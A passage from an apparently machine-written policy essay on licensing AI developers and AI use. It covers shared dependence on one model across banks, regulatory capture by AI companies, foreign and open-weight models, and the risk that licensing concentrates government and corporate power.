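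Approving each use separately would also repeat the problem with the wells. Every bank in a region might have enough staff to pass an inspection while all depend on the same model. The regulator would need to look at the banks together, and might require some to use a different model or be able to make loans without AI.

Even then, use licences would work better for government and finance than for the rest of the economy. Most of the wages lost to AI could come from ordinary office work, and few voters would accept needing a licence to use software that sorts invoices. Culture would be even harder to license, because requiring official permission to publish ideas written by AI would be censorship and could reduce people's influence more than the AI did.

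### Capture, foreign suppliers and concentrated power

Critics of licensing worry that developers will write the rules to suit themselves. In September, after Amodei published an earlier version of his plan, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow down. In his November proposal, Amodei asked for compulsory government powers, which partly addresses this concern. Stanton quotes him saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

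But companies also influence rules that other people write. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluations after fierce opposition. Licensing could make this influence more valuable, because a company that helped set the conditions could keep competitors out of the market.

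According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a lower compute threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation less obviously self-serving, but a very large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one. A government could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by using inspectors whom developers do not pay, publishing the reasons for its decisions and exempting small companies whose models pass basic tests.

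Foreign and open-weight models are a more serious difficulty. Refusing a developer an American licence would not stop an employer from downloading a Chinese model. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and American data centres, and preventing companies from copying American models. These measures could slow the development of China's best models, but they would do little to limit the use of models that are already available and good enough for office work. Licences for using AI would still apply to those models.

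Licensing could also concentrate power. A government that can block a model's training could threaten a developer whose models criticised it, or favour a company that supported it. The few companies with licences might gain even more influence over the economy. This is a particular concern because Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people could lose control includes governments that no longer depend on their citizens.

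Amodei wants a clearly defined process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions, and the Senate draft would let companies go to court. These safeguards would help, but they mainly protect developers. Citizens would need protection too, especially if the government came to rely on taxes from AI companies. It would then have a reason to keep granting licences, much as the Dutch government had a reason to keep extracting gas in Groningen. A legislature could have an independent body measure and publish how dependent the country had become on AI, while a different agency granted the licences and had to explain publicly whenever it ignored the first body's warnings.
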